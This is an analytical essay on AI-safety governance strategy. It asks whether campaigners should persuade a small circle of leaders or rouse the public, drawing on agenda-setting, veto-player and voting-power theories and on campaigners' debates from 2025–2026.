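# Elite and Mass Attention in Governing Catastrophic AI Risk

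## What elite and mass attention are, and what would make them distinct resources

In September 2026, dozens of members of the US Congress called for urgent action on artificial intelligence after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic publicly warned that the technology could kill everyone. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that the leaders who set Congress's timetable showed little urgency.

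Political attention to a problem is the time and thought people give it. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or its own behaviour. Elite attention to that risk comes from people who can start, stop or shape policy on it: heads of government, legislative leaders, key committee members, senior officials and their expert staff. Mass attention comes from the general public and from rank-and-file legislators ("backbenchers" in British usage), who have a vote but no leadership post or key committee role. Campaigners and funders who want governments to act have limited hours and money, so it matters to them whether elite and mass attention are two resources or one, and whether a few engaged decision-makers are worth more than many concerned ones.

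### Who holds which kind

What a person can do about AI policy depends heavily on the post they hold.

| Power | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader decide what reaches the floor; committee chairs decide which bills their committees take up | The cabinet controls most of the House of Commons' time, through the Leader of the House and the party whips | The Commission alone can propose most laws; political group leaders set the Parliament's agenda |
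| Veto or block | The president can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override | A government with a majority can vote a bill down or give it no time; the House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year | The Parliament or the Council of national ministers can reject a proposal |
| Draft | Committee staff write bills; agency officials write the rules under them | Civil servants and the government's specialist drafters | Commission officials, including the AI Office; members who act as rapporteurs write the Parliament's amendments |
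| Advise | White House advisers, members' own staff, the Congressional Research Service | Ministers' special advisers, the chief scientific adviser, the AI Security Institute | Commissioners' private offices, political group staff |
| None of these (mass attention) | The public; ordinary representatives and senators | The public; backbench MPs | The public; ordinary members of the Parliament |

Scheduling is the core of what political scientists call agenda control, the power to decide whether and when a proposal comes up. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bipartisan bill to test advanced AI systems but still had to press congressional leaders for a vote on it, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. When people change posts, they take their attention with them but leave behind the power that came with the post. An election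 or a reshuffle can therefore make a worried backbencher a committee chair overnight, or remove the one attentive minister from government, without anybody changing their mind about AI.

### A disputed boundary

Researchers do not agree on where to draw the line between elites and everyone else. Hoffmann-Lange (2018), in *Methods of Elite Identification*, defines elites as people or groups with regular and substantial influence on important decisions, and describes three ways of identifying them. The positional method lists the holders of top posts, and these lists have ranged from a few hundred names to more than 5,000. The decisional method identifies people who took part in actual decisions. Robert Dahl used it in New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s and found 50 top leaders and 1,063 lesser ones. The reputational method relies on informed people to name those with influence, and it tends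 to identify a small, closed group. The three methods produce different elites, and the size of each elite depends on the researcher's cut-off.

All three methods have trouble with AI. A positional list includes the committee chair who never uses the post. A decisional study misses the leader who keeps a bill off the floor, because no decision takes place; Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised that objection in 1962. Reputation is also an uncertain guide. Hoffmann-Lange reports that in one West German city, a person's reputation for power correlated only modestly (r = 0.43) with how central they were in the network of people who discussed policy with one another. Only three of Dahl's 50 top leaders had successfully started or vetoed policy in more than one field. This suggests that anyone counting elite attention to AI needs a list of people powerful on AI, and that a general list of the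 powerful may be a poor substitute.

AI-risk campaigners often use a much broader definition of elites. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, aims at the 100 or so people worldwide who set direction and the 1,000 or so advisers, staffers, think-tankers and senior journalists around them. Yet it counts as progress every member of Congress who has spoken publicly about loss of control or about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Congress has 535 voting members, who would fill about half of that worldwide list. Scholars can define elites just as broadly. *Elitism versus Populism* (Bram 2025) studies political elites through experiments with local politicians and state legislators. That definition is reasonable for studying how politicians differ from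 voters, but poorly suited to studying who can get a bill to a vote.

Where to draw the line is also unsettled for people with private power. *Who's Elite and How the Answer Matters to Politics* (2019) separates state elites, who are politicians and party officials, from interest elites, such as corporations and financiers, who try to influence them from outside the state. On this view, the head of an AI company is an interest elite, who competes for a minister's attention, often very successfully, but cannot schedule a vote.

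There is a good case for making rank-and-file legislators a third group. They have staff, they can question ministers and sponsor bills, and their votes are indispensable at the end: the US Senate needs 60 votes to pass most legislation. At that last stage a headcount, which gives every attentive person the same weight, is the right measure. Earlier on, office weighting, which counts people by the power of their posts, fits better. (Where party discipline is strong, as in Britain, backbenchers usually vote as the whips ask, and the case for a separate group is weaker.)

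The choice between two groups and three changes how to interpret the evidence. With two groups, the events of September 2026 look like a rise in mass attention that elites did not share. With three, ordinary legislators reacted within days to a warning from company insiders while their leaders did not, and the episode provides no evidence about the public. Similarly, an experiment on state legislators would be evidence about the middle group, and only indirectly about a Speaker or a voter. Grouping ordinary legislators with the public isolates agenda control, which voters and backbenchers both lack. But it also creates a "mass" whose members differ enormously in what they know and can do, and makes it easy to mistake a count of legislators for public opinion.

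### Scarcity, salience and depth

Attention is worth treating as a resource because it is scarce. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in context in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Attention is scarcer still among elites. Citizens can worry about different things at the same time, and a legislature's committees can work in parallel, but an institution has to move from handling many issues to handling one before it can make a decision. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, calls this step the "serial shift". When the alarm over AI broke out, the House had four days of session left before the election. Staff time is also limited. One committee's senior Democrat told Solender that it "would be a waste" for staff to study AI at length if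 a special committee could do it for them.

Salience is how high a person ranks an issue, unprompted, among everything they care about. Prompted concern is the worry they express when a pollster asks about the issue directly. The two can differ widely. The CeSIA essay describes prompted concern about AI as rising while AI hardly appears in polls that ask people to name their own priorities. Politicians can show a similar gap. A senator who answers a reporter's question about AI is showing prompted concern, while the topics senators raise among themselves are closer to salience. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at a policy lunch in the middle of the September alarm, several of them told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

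The usual gauge of public salience is a survey question about the "most important problem" facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that it mixes up two things, how much an issue matters to people and how badly it is going. His model gives each issue a score for each person:

score = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|<sup>*x*</sup>

Here *b* is the weight the person puts on the issue (the weights add up to 1), *S* is what the person wants, *Q* is the policy or outcome they have, and *x* is usually 1 or 2. The most important problem is the issue with the highest score. For example, a hypothetical voter gives AI a weight of 0.4 and prices a weight of 0.3, and the gap between *S* and *Q* is 2 for AI and 4 for prices. With *x* = 1, the scores are 0.8 for AI and 1.2 for prices, so the voter names prices despite caring more about AI. If inflation eases and the gap on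 prices halves, the score for prices falls to 0.6 and the voter names AI, though their view of AI has not changed.

In American polls from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that people named the economy as the most important problem more often when economic indicators worsened, and foreign affairs more often when dislike of Russia grew. Replacing "problem" with "issue" in the question does not remove this effect. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people gave strikingly similar answers to the two wordings and concluded that a good measure of importance was still missing. The effect probably lowers the ranking of catastrophic AI risk in particular, because the catastrophe has not happened and people have little present harm to notice. A low ranking may therefore hide a fair amount of underlying importance.

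Breadth is how many people attend to a risk. Depth is how far each of them has gone, from having heard of it, to believing it, to ranking it high, to acting on it. The CeSIA essay has its own ladder for policymakers:

- Level 0: aware that serious people think there is a big problem
- Level 1: convinced of the risk
- Level 2: actively pushing for safety
- Level 3: pushing for it even at some cost or in isolation

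By its author's count, 40 members of Congress had spoken publicly about AGI or loss of control, and roughly three had reached Level 3. A headcount would give only the first figure. But the ladder measures agreement along with attention. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", which puts him near the bottom, although he had plainly given the subject some thought. Persuading a leader who has heard the argument and rejected it requires a quite different approach from persuading one who has never heard it.

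Neglectedness is how few resources already go to a problem. Donors look for it because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than those who join later. AI safety governance seems neglected overall. The CeSIA essay estimates that about 500 people and 45 non-technical organisations work on it, while 3,907 non-governmental organisations have observer status at the UN's climate convention. The essay admits that the comparison is loose, because the climate observers include industry groups and the AI count covers only safety organisations. But a cause can get a lot of elite attention and little mass attention, or the reverse. Dozens of officials may work on a technical export rule that no voters follow, while a scandal may fill the news for weeks before any official works on it. A topic that gets a lot of attention can also contain neglected problems. The essay reports that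 518 of 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "cyber" and one contained "takeover". Officials reading the submissions would have found very little about losing control of AI, although a word search misses submissions that make the same point in other terms.

### Three tests of distinctness

Elite and mass attention are distinct resources if each can rise or fall without the other, if they have different effects, and if one does not easily turn into the other.

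Separate movement is the easiest of these to look for. Public concern might climb for years while leaders' schedules stay the same, or a head of government might take up the issue before voters have heard of it. The comparison has to cover the same period and the same depth of attention. It also has to separate attention from agreement. In September 2026, Roll Call reported that the Speaker had called fears of AI wiping out humanity overstated, but had also said that he and the president were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Political leaders were giving the issue some time, even though the Speaker did not share those fears. A measure that treats disagreement as inattention would show a gap in attention that may not exist. Joint movement is also ambiguous, since one frightening event can alarm voters and ministers on the same day without either group influencing the other.

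Research on the news media suggests how the effects might differ. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, compared 19 studies of whether press coverage changes what politicians attend to. Almost half found a strong effect, and several found almost none. Much of the disagreement came from differences in what the researchers measured. Those who found strong effects had looked at symbolic agendas, such as presidential speeches and press briefings; the effect on laws and budgets was much weaker. Sevenans and Vliegenthart also class parliamentary questions as symbolic. Press coverage is only a rough stand-in for public attention, but if the pattern carries over, mass attention alone would produce speeches and parliamentary questions, while draft laws, votes and funding would require elite attention. Laws that passed amid widespread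 public worry but without an engaged leader would count against this, as would repeated cases of engaged leaders producing nothing beyond speeches.

Conversion is the hardest to judge because it runs in both directions. Public worry can make a leader fear for the next election, and a leader's speech can make the public worry. The CeSIA essay calls its campaigns on policymakers and on the public "mostly independent", yet it says the public campaign is meant to make inaction politically damaging, which is a way of turning mass attention into elite attention. Promotion can also convert attention, since backbenchers sometimes become ministers. Some conversion surely happens, so the useful questions are how much and how quickly. If public concern reliably won leaders' time within a few months, mass attention would be an early stage of elite attention, and campaigners could work on whichever was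 easier to gain. If it took ten years, a historian might still treat the two as one resource, but they would be distinct for someone who expects dangerous AI within three years.

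## Theories of why a few decision-makers might outweigh many

A worried voter and a worried Senate majority leader can affect policy differently for several reasons. Leaders have little time, certain posts carry a veto, and voting rules give some people far more chances than others to decide an outcome. In other theories, about how political conflicts spread, the public has a much larger role.

### Leaders take issues one at a time

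In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) start from the observation that people can hold only a few things in short-term memory, so they deal with problems one after another and are bad at comparing them. Governments have the same "bottleneck of attention", which underlies the serial shift that Lewallen describes. The committees, agencies and interest groups that specialise in one area form a policy subsystem. The many subsystems work in parallel and mostly adjust policy in small steps. Major changes need the president, Congress as a whole or the courts, which take up only one or a few prominent issues at a time.

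If this is right, an official and a leader who are both paying attention to AI can do quite different things about it. The official might tighten a testing standard under an existing law, while a new law would have to compete with other issues for the leader's attention. Whether a warning leads to a new law can therefore depend on how many other issues the leader is facing at the time.

Jones and Baumgartner expect leaders to neglect problems for long periods and then overreact, a pattern they call "punctuated equilibrium" after a theory of evolution in which species change in bursts. Problems build up in the meantime, so leaders who turn to them often make a large correction. A leader's attention can therefore achieve a lot quickly, though the result may be poor. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) treat the 2017 US tax law as a prime example of what happens when a legislature handles information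 badly. Republican majorities moved it through both chambers in five weeks, despite the complexity of the tax code.

The main problem with using this theory as a case for elites is that leaders rarely turn to an issue on their own. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how crime became a federal issue in the United States in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three trends was the main cause. Leaders' attention may have been necessary for the law, but public alarm may have largely produced that attention.

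Getting an issue on the agenda also does not guarantee a result. Jones and Baumgartner observe that hearings are fairly easy to get but action is much harder, so a count of AI hearings would probably overstate how close Congress is to legislating.

Leaders do not always need public alarm to take up an issue. Lewallen points out that policymakers schedule some issues to return at intervals, which guarantees that those issues eventually get attention. An AI law with an expiry date would return to Congress whether or not voters were thinking about it. Brief attention from leaders can also have lasting effects, because the agencies and rules they create in a crisis usually stay in place after attention fades.

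### Policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the classic account of why governments take up an idea when they do. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, three separate streams run through government. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream contains elections, interest-group campaigns and shifts in public mood, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that even the appointment of a new judge can shift this stream.

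A proposal gets onto the agenda when the three streams meet in a "policy window", which usually closes again quickly. A crisis or accident can open one, and so can a policy entrepreneur, a person who puts time and reputation into a proposal and looks for a problem to attach it to. In September 2026, alarm over AI supplied a problem and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill supplied a proposal, but the politics was missing because congressional leaders were in no hurry.

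Kingdon argued that presidents, cabinet members and prominent legislators do most to decide which subjects government takes up, while staff, civil servants and academics do most to decide which proposals are available. A campaigner who has persuaded only a head of government may therefore find that nobody has drafted a workable proposal, while one who has persuaded only the specialists may wait years for an opportunity to advance one. Public mood matters in this account mainly because politicians sense it and adjust their view of what the public will accept.

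Using Kingdon's model, a researcher who studies a law that passed can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment, but it is much less clear how anyone could have recognised the window in advance. The model also covers only the early part of lawmaking. An issue can reach the agenda through an open window and then fail in a vote.

### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the law can change. Constitutions create some veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, and party politics creates others, such as the partners in a coalition government. Tsebelis argues that policy generally becomes harder to change as veto players grow more numerous and their views move further apart. Koenig and Braeuninger (1996) make the related point that a bill needing a majority in each of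 several legislative chambers is vulnerable to many veto players.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that AI laws range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict) and that the current law stands at 2. The House wants 6, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 3. Each will accept any law that is closer to its own ideal than the current law is:

- The House accepts anything between 2 and 10.
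- The Senate accepts anything between 2 and 8.
- The president accepts anything between 2 and 4.

Only a law between 2 and 4 can pass. If campaigners move the House from 6 to 8, that range does not change. If they move the president from 3 to 4, the president will accept anything up to 6, so the strictest law that can pass rises from 4 to 6. Persuasion is therefore useful only when it is aimed at the most reluctant veto player. Within the range, whoever writes the proposal has the advantage. The House would choose a law just under 4, and the president would choose 3.

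A veto can only block policy, however, so the theory gives limited support to the case for elite attention. A president who comes to favour strict AI rules removes one obstacle, but somebody still has to write the bill and a majority has to vote for it. Tsebelis also takes veto players' preferences as given, which is an awkward assumption for a new subject such as catastrophic AI risk, where many of them may not have settled views and a single briefing could change what they want.

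Attention from a veto player can also hurt a cause. Jones and Baumgartner open their book with a July 2003 Senate speech in which James Inhofe, then chairman of the environment committee, called catastrophic global warming a hoax. Climate campaigners would have been better off with a chairman who paid less attention to the issue.

### Voting power

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, turned the idea of a decisive vote into a number. Their method has four steps:

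1. List every order in which the voters could join in support of a bill.
2. In each order, add up the votes until the bill has enough to pass.
3. Mark the voter who brings the total up to that point. This voter is "pivotal".
4. Divide the number of orders in which a voter is pivotal by the total number of orders. The result is that voter's power.

*n* voters can be ordered in *n*! ways (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). The lecture slides *Sequential Coalitions* give an example with three voters, each of which could be a party that votes as a bloc. A has 7 votes, B has 5 and C has 4, and a bill needs 11 to pass.

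| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7, **12**, 16 | B |
| A, C, B | 7, **11**, 16 | C |
| B, A, C | 5, **12**, 16 | A |
| B, C, A | 5, 9, **16** | A |
| C, A, B | 4, **11**, 16 | A |
| C, B, A | 4, 9, **16** | A |

Nothing can pass without A, which is pivotal in four of the six orders and so has two-thirds of the power with 44% of the votes. B and C have one-sixth each, although B has more votes than C. One more vote for B would change nobody's power, but two more would let B and C reach 11 by themselves. A would then lose its veto, and each of the three would have a third of the power. Extra supporters can therefore add no power until their number reaches a threshold, and then add a lot.

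Shapley and Shubik also give a general rule that helps with the case of one official facing many legislators. Suppose that a bill needs the official's consent and the votes of *M* out of *N* councillors. The official's power and the councillors' combined power are then in the ratio

*N* − *M* + 1 : *M*

With 100 councillors and 51 votes needed, the official has almost as much power as the whole council, a ratio of 50 to 51, and about 98 times as much as any one councillor. If the council needs 60 votes to act, the ratio falls to 41 to 60, and the official has about 68 times the power of a single councillor. A body gains power when fewer of its members can block action, because the last few votes needed are harder to get.

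For the US system, Shapley and Shubik calculated a power ratio of roughly 2 : 9 : 350 for a representative, a senator and the president. The president has less power than in the council example because Congress can override a veto, but still counts for about 39 senators or 175 representatives. In 1954 there were 435 representatives and 96 senators, so on this scale the House had 870 units of power, the Senate had 864 and the president had 350, or about 17% of the total. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy puts the president's share at 16% with today's Congress.

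The exact ratio of power between offices depends heavily on the method. The Banzhaf index, another measure, ignores the order in which voters join and counts the winning groups that would lose if a given voter left. According to the Institute, it gives the president only 4% of the power, the Senate 33% and the House 63%. Dividing by the number of members makes the president worth about 12 senators or 28 representatives. The ranking of the offices depends much less on the method. *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (Powers, 2017) proved that the president ranks above a senator, and a senator above a representative, on every index of this general type. The mathematics therefore supports some form of weighting by office when measuring attention to AI, but it does not justify using 175 as a multiplier.

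The index also leaves out most of what makes a legislative leader powerful. Herne and Nurmi (1993) note in *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power* that such measures overlook agenda control. The Senate majority leader has one vote out of 100 and therefore gets the same score as the newest senator. The index gives no weight to a committee chair's power over scheduling or to the staff who draft the bill. It ignores party membership, because it treats every order in which senators could join a coalition as equally likely. Nor does it account for a respected member who brings ten colleagues along.

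The model can be extended to include gatekeepers. In this version, a bill needs 51 votes in a single chamber of 100 members, and a committee chair, a floor leader and a president, none of them among the 100, can each stop it with no possibility of override. By the same method, each gatekeeper has about 29% of the power and the 100 members share the remaining 13%, so one gatekeeper has more than 200 times the power of an ordinary member. These figures are a rough upper limit on gatekeepers' power, since real legislatures have ways around them and chairs who defy their colleagues can lose their posts.

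An ordinary legislator sometimes holds a large share of voting power. When Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001, the votes available in the US Senate, including the Republican vice president's casting vote, split 50–50–1. Any two of the three sides could make a majority, so the index gives Jeffords one-third of the voting power, as much as either party. Campaigners who ignore backbenchers because they rarely matter risk overlooking someone in his position.

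### Drawing in the public

E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People* (1960) is probably the best starting point for the case in favour of mass attention. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight whose outcome depends on what the watching crowd does. The losing side has good reason to draw in bystanders, while the winning side wants to keep the matter private. Anyone who counts only the power of the original participants will misjudge the result, because the two sides are also fighting over how many people take part.

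Baumgartner and colleagues build on this idea in their account of policy monopolies, which are subsystems that a single interest dominates. A monopoly lasts as long as outsiders stay apathetic. It depends on a simple, attractive public image, and if that image changes, outsiders begin to feel that the subject is their business. For example, civilian nuclear power in the United States was associated with economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage, the monopoly began to collapse. Newcomers to a policy area typically want change, and they often overwhelm the people who used to control it.

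A gatekeeper such as a committee chair or agency head has power over an issue partly because few others care about it. Once many people care, other committees claim jurisdiction, party leaders take an interest, and campaigners who have failed in one institution can try another. Mass attention can therefore remove a decision from gatekeepers' control without changing their minds.

The risk of widening a conflict is that nobody can choose which bystanders join in, or on which side. A wider audience may oppose strict AI rules, or may care mostly about jobs and electricity bills and push for laws that do little about catastrophic risk. If the issue becomes a fight between parties, it may also lose supporters it had while it was obscure. Schattschneider's advice suits people who are losing and have little to protect, but it is much less attractive to a campaigner who already has access to a sympathetic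 minister.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and argues that managers tended to get the rules they wanted as long as voters paid little attention. Politicians had little to gain from mastering a technical subject that voters didn't ask about, so they relied on what business told them and often left the details to informal committees where business was well represented. When voters paid more attention, politicians could win votes by standing up to managers, whose expertise and lobbying then had much less influence.

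AI regulation seems to fit the conditions for quiet politics fairly well, because it is technical and the companies have much of the relevant knowledge. If Culpepper is right, what elites do with their attention depends on whether the public is watching, so elite and mass attention are not simple substitutes. An official who studies AI closely while voters ignore it will hear mostly from the companies, but might write a stricter rule in the same hours if voters ranked the issue high.

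Concern that people express only when asked would not be enough for this. A politician has to believe the issue is salient enough to affect how people vote. Public attention also fades, and officials and lobbyists usually write a law's detailed rules after voters have stopped watching. The theory is less useful for explaining cases where business is divided, as AI companies may be when some favour testing requirements that others oppose. And loud politics does not guarantee that business loses, since a company can run its own public campaign.

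### A law with several gates

A hypothetical legislature with a single chamber of 100 members illustrates when elite attention and mass attention are each useful. A bill to require safety tests for advanced AI needs a leader to schedule it, 51 votes, and the president's signature. If the president vetoes it, 67 votes can override the veto.

| Leader schedules a vote? | Supporters in the chamber | President signs? | Result |
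|---|---|---|---|
| No | 55 | Yes | No vote |
| No | 80 | Yes | No vote |
| Yes | 45 | Yes | Fails, six votes short |
| Yes | 51 | Yes | Becomes law |
| Yes | 60 | No | Vetoed |
| Yes | 80 | No | Becomes law over the veto |

While the leader refuses to schedule the bill, going from 55 supporters to 80 achieves nothing, even though it would look like a huge success by headcount. With an engaged leader but only 45 supporters, the bill also fails, and six more backbenchers would help more than any further enthusiasm from the leader. In the last two rows, the president opposes the bill, but twenty more supporters are enough to override the veto.

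Real campaigners have to work with probabilities. Suppose that the leader has a 10% chance of scheduling the bill, that the chamber has a 60% chance of passing it if it comes up, and that the president has an 80% chance of signing it. If these chances are independent and nobody attempts an override, the bill's chance of becoming law is

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048

or about 5%. Raising the chamber's chance from 60% to 90% brings the total to only 7.2%. Raising the leader's chance from 10% to 50% brings it to 24%. The positions reverse if the leader is keen and the chamber is not. With a 90% chance of scheduling, a 10% chance of passage and the same president, the total is 7.2%. Making the leader certain to act lifts it to 8%, while raising the chamber's chance to 50% lifts it to 36%.

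The effort required also matters. In the first of these situations, 25 meetings with backbenchers might raise the chamber's chance from 60% to 90%. The same effort spent on the leader would be just as good if it raised the leader's chance from 10% to 15%. A campaigner who thinks the leader can't be persuaded should still choose the backbenchers, or wait for a new leader.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the gates are independent. Leaders notice when a bill has 80 supporters, and some legislatures let members act without their leaders. In the US House, for example, 218 members can sign a "discharge petition" to force a bill out of committee. If the extra backbenchers also raised the leader's chance of scheduling the bill from 10% to 40%, the total would go from 4.8% to 28.8%, more than the 24% from persuading the leader alone. Leaders can also influence backbenchers.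 If a leader who was 50% likely to schedule the bill also raised the chamber's chance of passing it from 60% to 80%, the total would be 32%. The choice of target therefore depends largely on how strongly leaders respond to numbers and how readily backbenchers follow leaders.

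## What AI-risk campaigners argue about whom to persuade

Campaigners have to choose whom to persuade without knowing how strongly leaders respond to the number of supporters a cause has, or how readily backbenchers follow leaders. Some try to persuade a small circle of officials and advisers, while others want to rouse voters. The campaign group ControlAI tries to inform both legislators and the public.

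### A circle of a thousand people

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, CeSIA's head argues that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, and that this is the main reason they don't worry about it. The estimate comes largely from personal experience. At least a third of the policymakers CeSIA's head had met at international forums did not know that serious people see a big problem, which puts them below the bottom step of the essay's ladder of belief.

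Campaigners try to move each person up the ladder's four steps. A policy advocate who writes as Mass_Driver commented that the steps were uneven and proposed eight instead, which CeSIA's head accepted. The eight-step version separates politicians who agree in private from those who say so in public, and its top step is for politicians who win over their colleagues. Any count of public statements will miss some of the people this strategy has reached, such as ministers who agree but keep quiet.

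CeSIA's head argues against trying to persuade the president directly, because campaigners cannot get to Donald Trump and because a president's opinion is roughly the average of his advisers' opinions, which depend on the press and the people around them. CeSIA's head also argues that laws need officials who believe in them. The European Union has barely enforced its Digital Services Act against social media companies, and its AI Act could go the same way. The argument about enforcement is good, but the one about advisers is weaker, because presidents choose their advisers and can replace the ones who disagree.

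The essay compares a meeting with a minister's chief of staff to deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps. In research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, ten minutes of deep canvassing shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 53rd. The essay infers that half an hour with an official who has twenty other priorities should achieve "almost nothing". It argues that officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people, so funders should stop treating a second or third group with the same message as a waste.

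ControlAI reports nearly the opposite in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a 2026 appeal to donors. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks.) The group says that a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone's support. Both accounts may be right, since signing a statement takes much less commitment from a politician than spending months on a bill. The comparison with canvassing is also loose, because voters usually have opinions already on the subjects canvassers raise, whereas an official who has never heard of losing control of AI has no existing opinion to defend.

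Repetition on this scale looks feasible. If 1,000 people each need to hear the argument from three sources, campaigners have to hold 3,000 meetings. By the essay's figures, about a fifth of the 500 people in AI safety governance do advocacy, so each advocate would need to hold 30 meetings. One ControlAI staff member held more than 150 in a year and a half. Getting meetings is probably a bigger obstacle than finding people to hold them.

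CeSIA's head also complains that super PACs, the American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, target the general public and rarely reach decision-makers. That is fair for advisers, agency officials and foreign ministers, who never face American voters. It is less convincing for elected leaders, because a committee chair who watches a colleague lose to super PAC money will understand the risk of opposing the donors without meeting them. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two super PACs to unseat politicians they saw as unhelpful to AI development.

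The most serious objection came from a reader called Juan, who disputed the essay's claim that persuading policymakers and persuading the public are mostly independent, arguing that elected politicians need votes and their staff answer to them, so public pressure is one of the main reasons politicians engage with a problem. CeSIA's head replied that the link is too loose and slow to matter in the time available. American polls had shown majority support for AI regulation for a while, but the White House had mostly not acted. In France, a video on superintelligence that CeSIA helped to bring about got five million views, but CeSIA's concrete policy successes followed face-to-face conversations. The biggest advances often came when one legislator cared a lot, as with Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, who each carried a state AI safety bill.

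This reply is weaker than it looks. The polls measured the concern people express when asked, and advocates of public campaigns agree that this kind of concern does little by itself. They want to raise the issue's salience, which the polls do not test. Wiener and Bores were state legislators, and a list of the world's thousand most influential policymakers would probably have left out at least one of them. Their bills are better evidence for looking widely for a champion than for concentrating on the most influential policymakers.

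Another difficulty is that some officials have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reported after a summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles find talk of very powerful AI slightly discrediting because they see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. CeSIA's head sees this as a reason to send messengers with no ties to American companies. That may help with officials who distrust the messenger, but it will not change the minds of those who have weighed the evidence and find the risk remote.

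### Demand from voters

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the low salience of AI but draws the opposite conclusion. When voters rank an issue low, elites and industry settle it among themselves. In the United States, which has a strong technology lobby and an administration that favours fast development, they will probably choose speed. Campaigners who talk only to officials are therefore competing where the companies are strongest, much as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict.

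Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction have not roused the public. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. Most people badly underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid jump in AI abilities sounds like fiction to them. People also engage more with dangers that resemble something in their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Messages about work and children face none of these obstacles, and in a test they were the most likely to make Americans say they would act.

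The proposed campaign would begin with the issues of jobs and children. It would concentrate on groups who already vote, protest and follow the news, and their pressure would become "policy demand" for rules that reduce AI risks in general. A smaller number of active voters would matter more to this plan than many who pay attention but do not act.

Nuclear war is a difficult case for the theory, because the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved the public with a story about mass death. The paper attributes this to the fact that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, the extinction message may be weak only temporarily, since a serious AI accident could give people the personal reference point they now lack.

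Campaigners who favour persuading the public disagree about the message and the method. Thane Ruthenis, who has largely given up on persuading policymakers, worries in *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* (2025) that small protests will mean people first hear about the risk from protesters who seem like cranks. An organiser for the protest group PauseAI replied there that, in its leafleters' experience, a quarter to a half of passers-by are open to the idea of extinction or have already heard of it, and that most of the others pay more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses. These are only impressions, but they suggest that the best opening depends on the listener.

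Opponents of a mass movement worry most about partisanship. If one party adopts AI safety and the other turns against it, campaigners lose half of the legislators they might have worked with, and any law that passes will reflect the first party's wider outlook. Slogans and false claims also spread easily in public debate, so a technical point that officials would accept in a private briefing may get lost in a national argument. Changing the minds of millions of people also takes longer than lobbying. Governments deal with the risk of asteroid impacts without any popular demand, and early American measures on AI, such as export controls on advanced chips, owed little to voters.

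Asteroid defence is a poor guide to AI, however, because it doesn't threaten the profits of a powerful industry. Supporters of a public campaign can also reply that years of quiet persuasion have not produced strict rules. CeSIA's head, defending advocacy in general, points out that AI policy is already partisan. Climate change offers evidence for both sides, since campaigners built a mass movement around a danger that lay mostly in the future, but the issue now divides American parties about as sharply as any.

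The worry this plan would raise also would not necessarily lead people to support the law it hopes to get. A parent frightened by chatbots may want age limits, and a worker may want retraining or a tax on automation, but none of these would make losing control of an advanced system less likely. Another comment on the CeSIA essay suggests telling people who worry about racist AI that companies cannot reliably control how their systems behave, which is true and leads directly to the subject of catastrophic risk. Some measures would address both everyday harms and catastrophic risk, and independent testing and incident reporting might appeal to people worried about either. Whether a public campaign reduces catastrophic risk therefore depends heavily on which laws it asks for, but Trippenbach and colleagues tested only messages.

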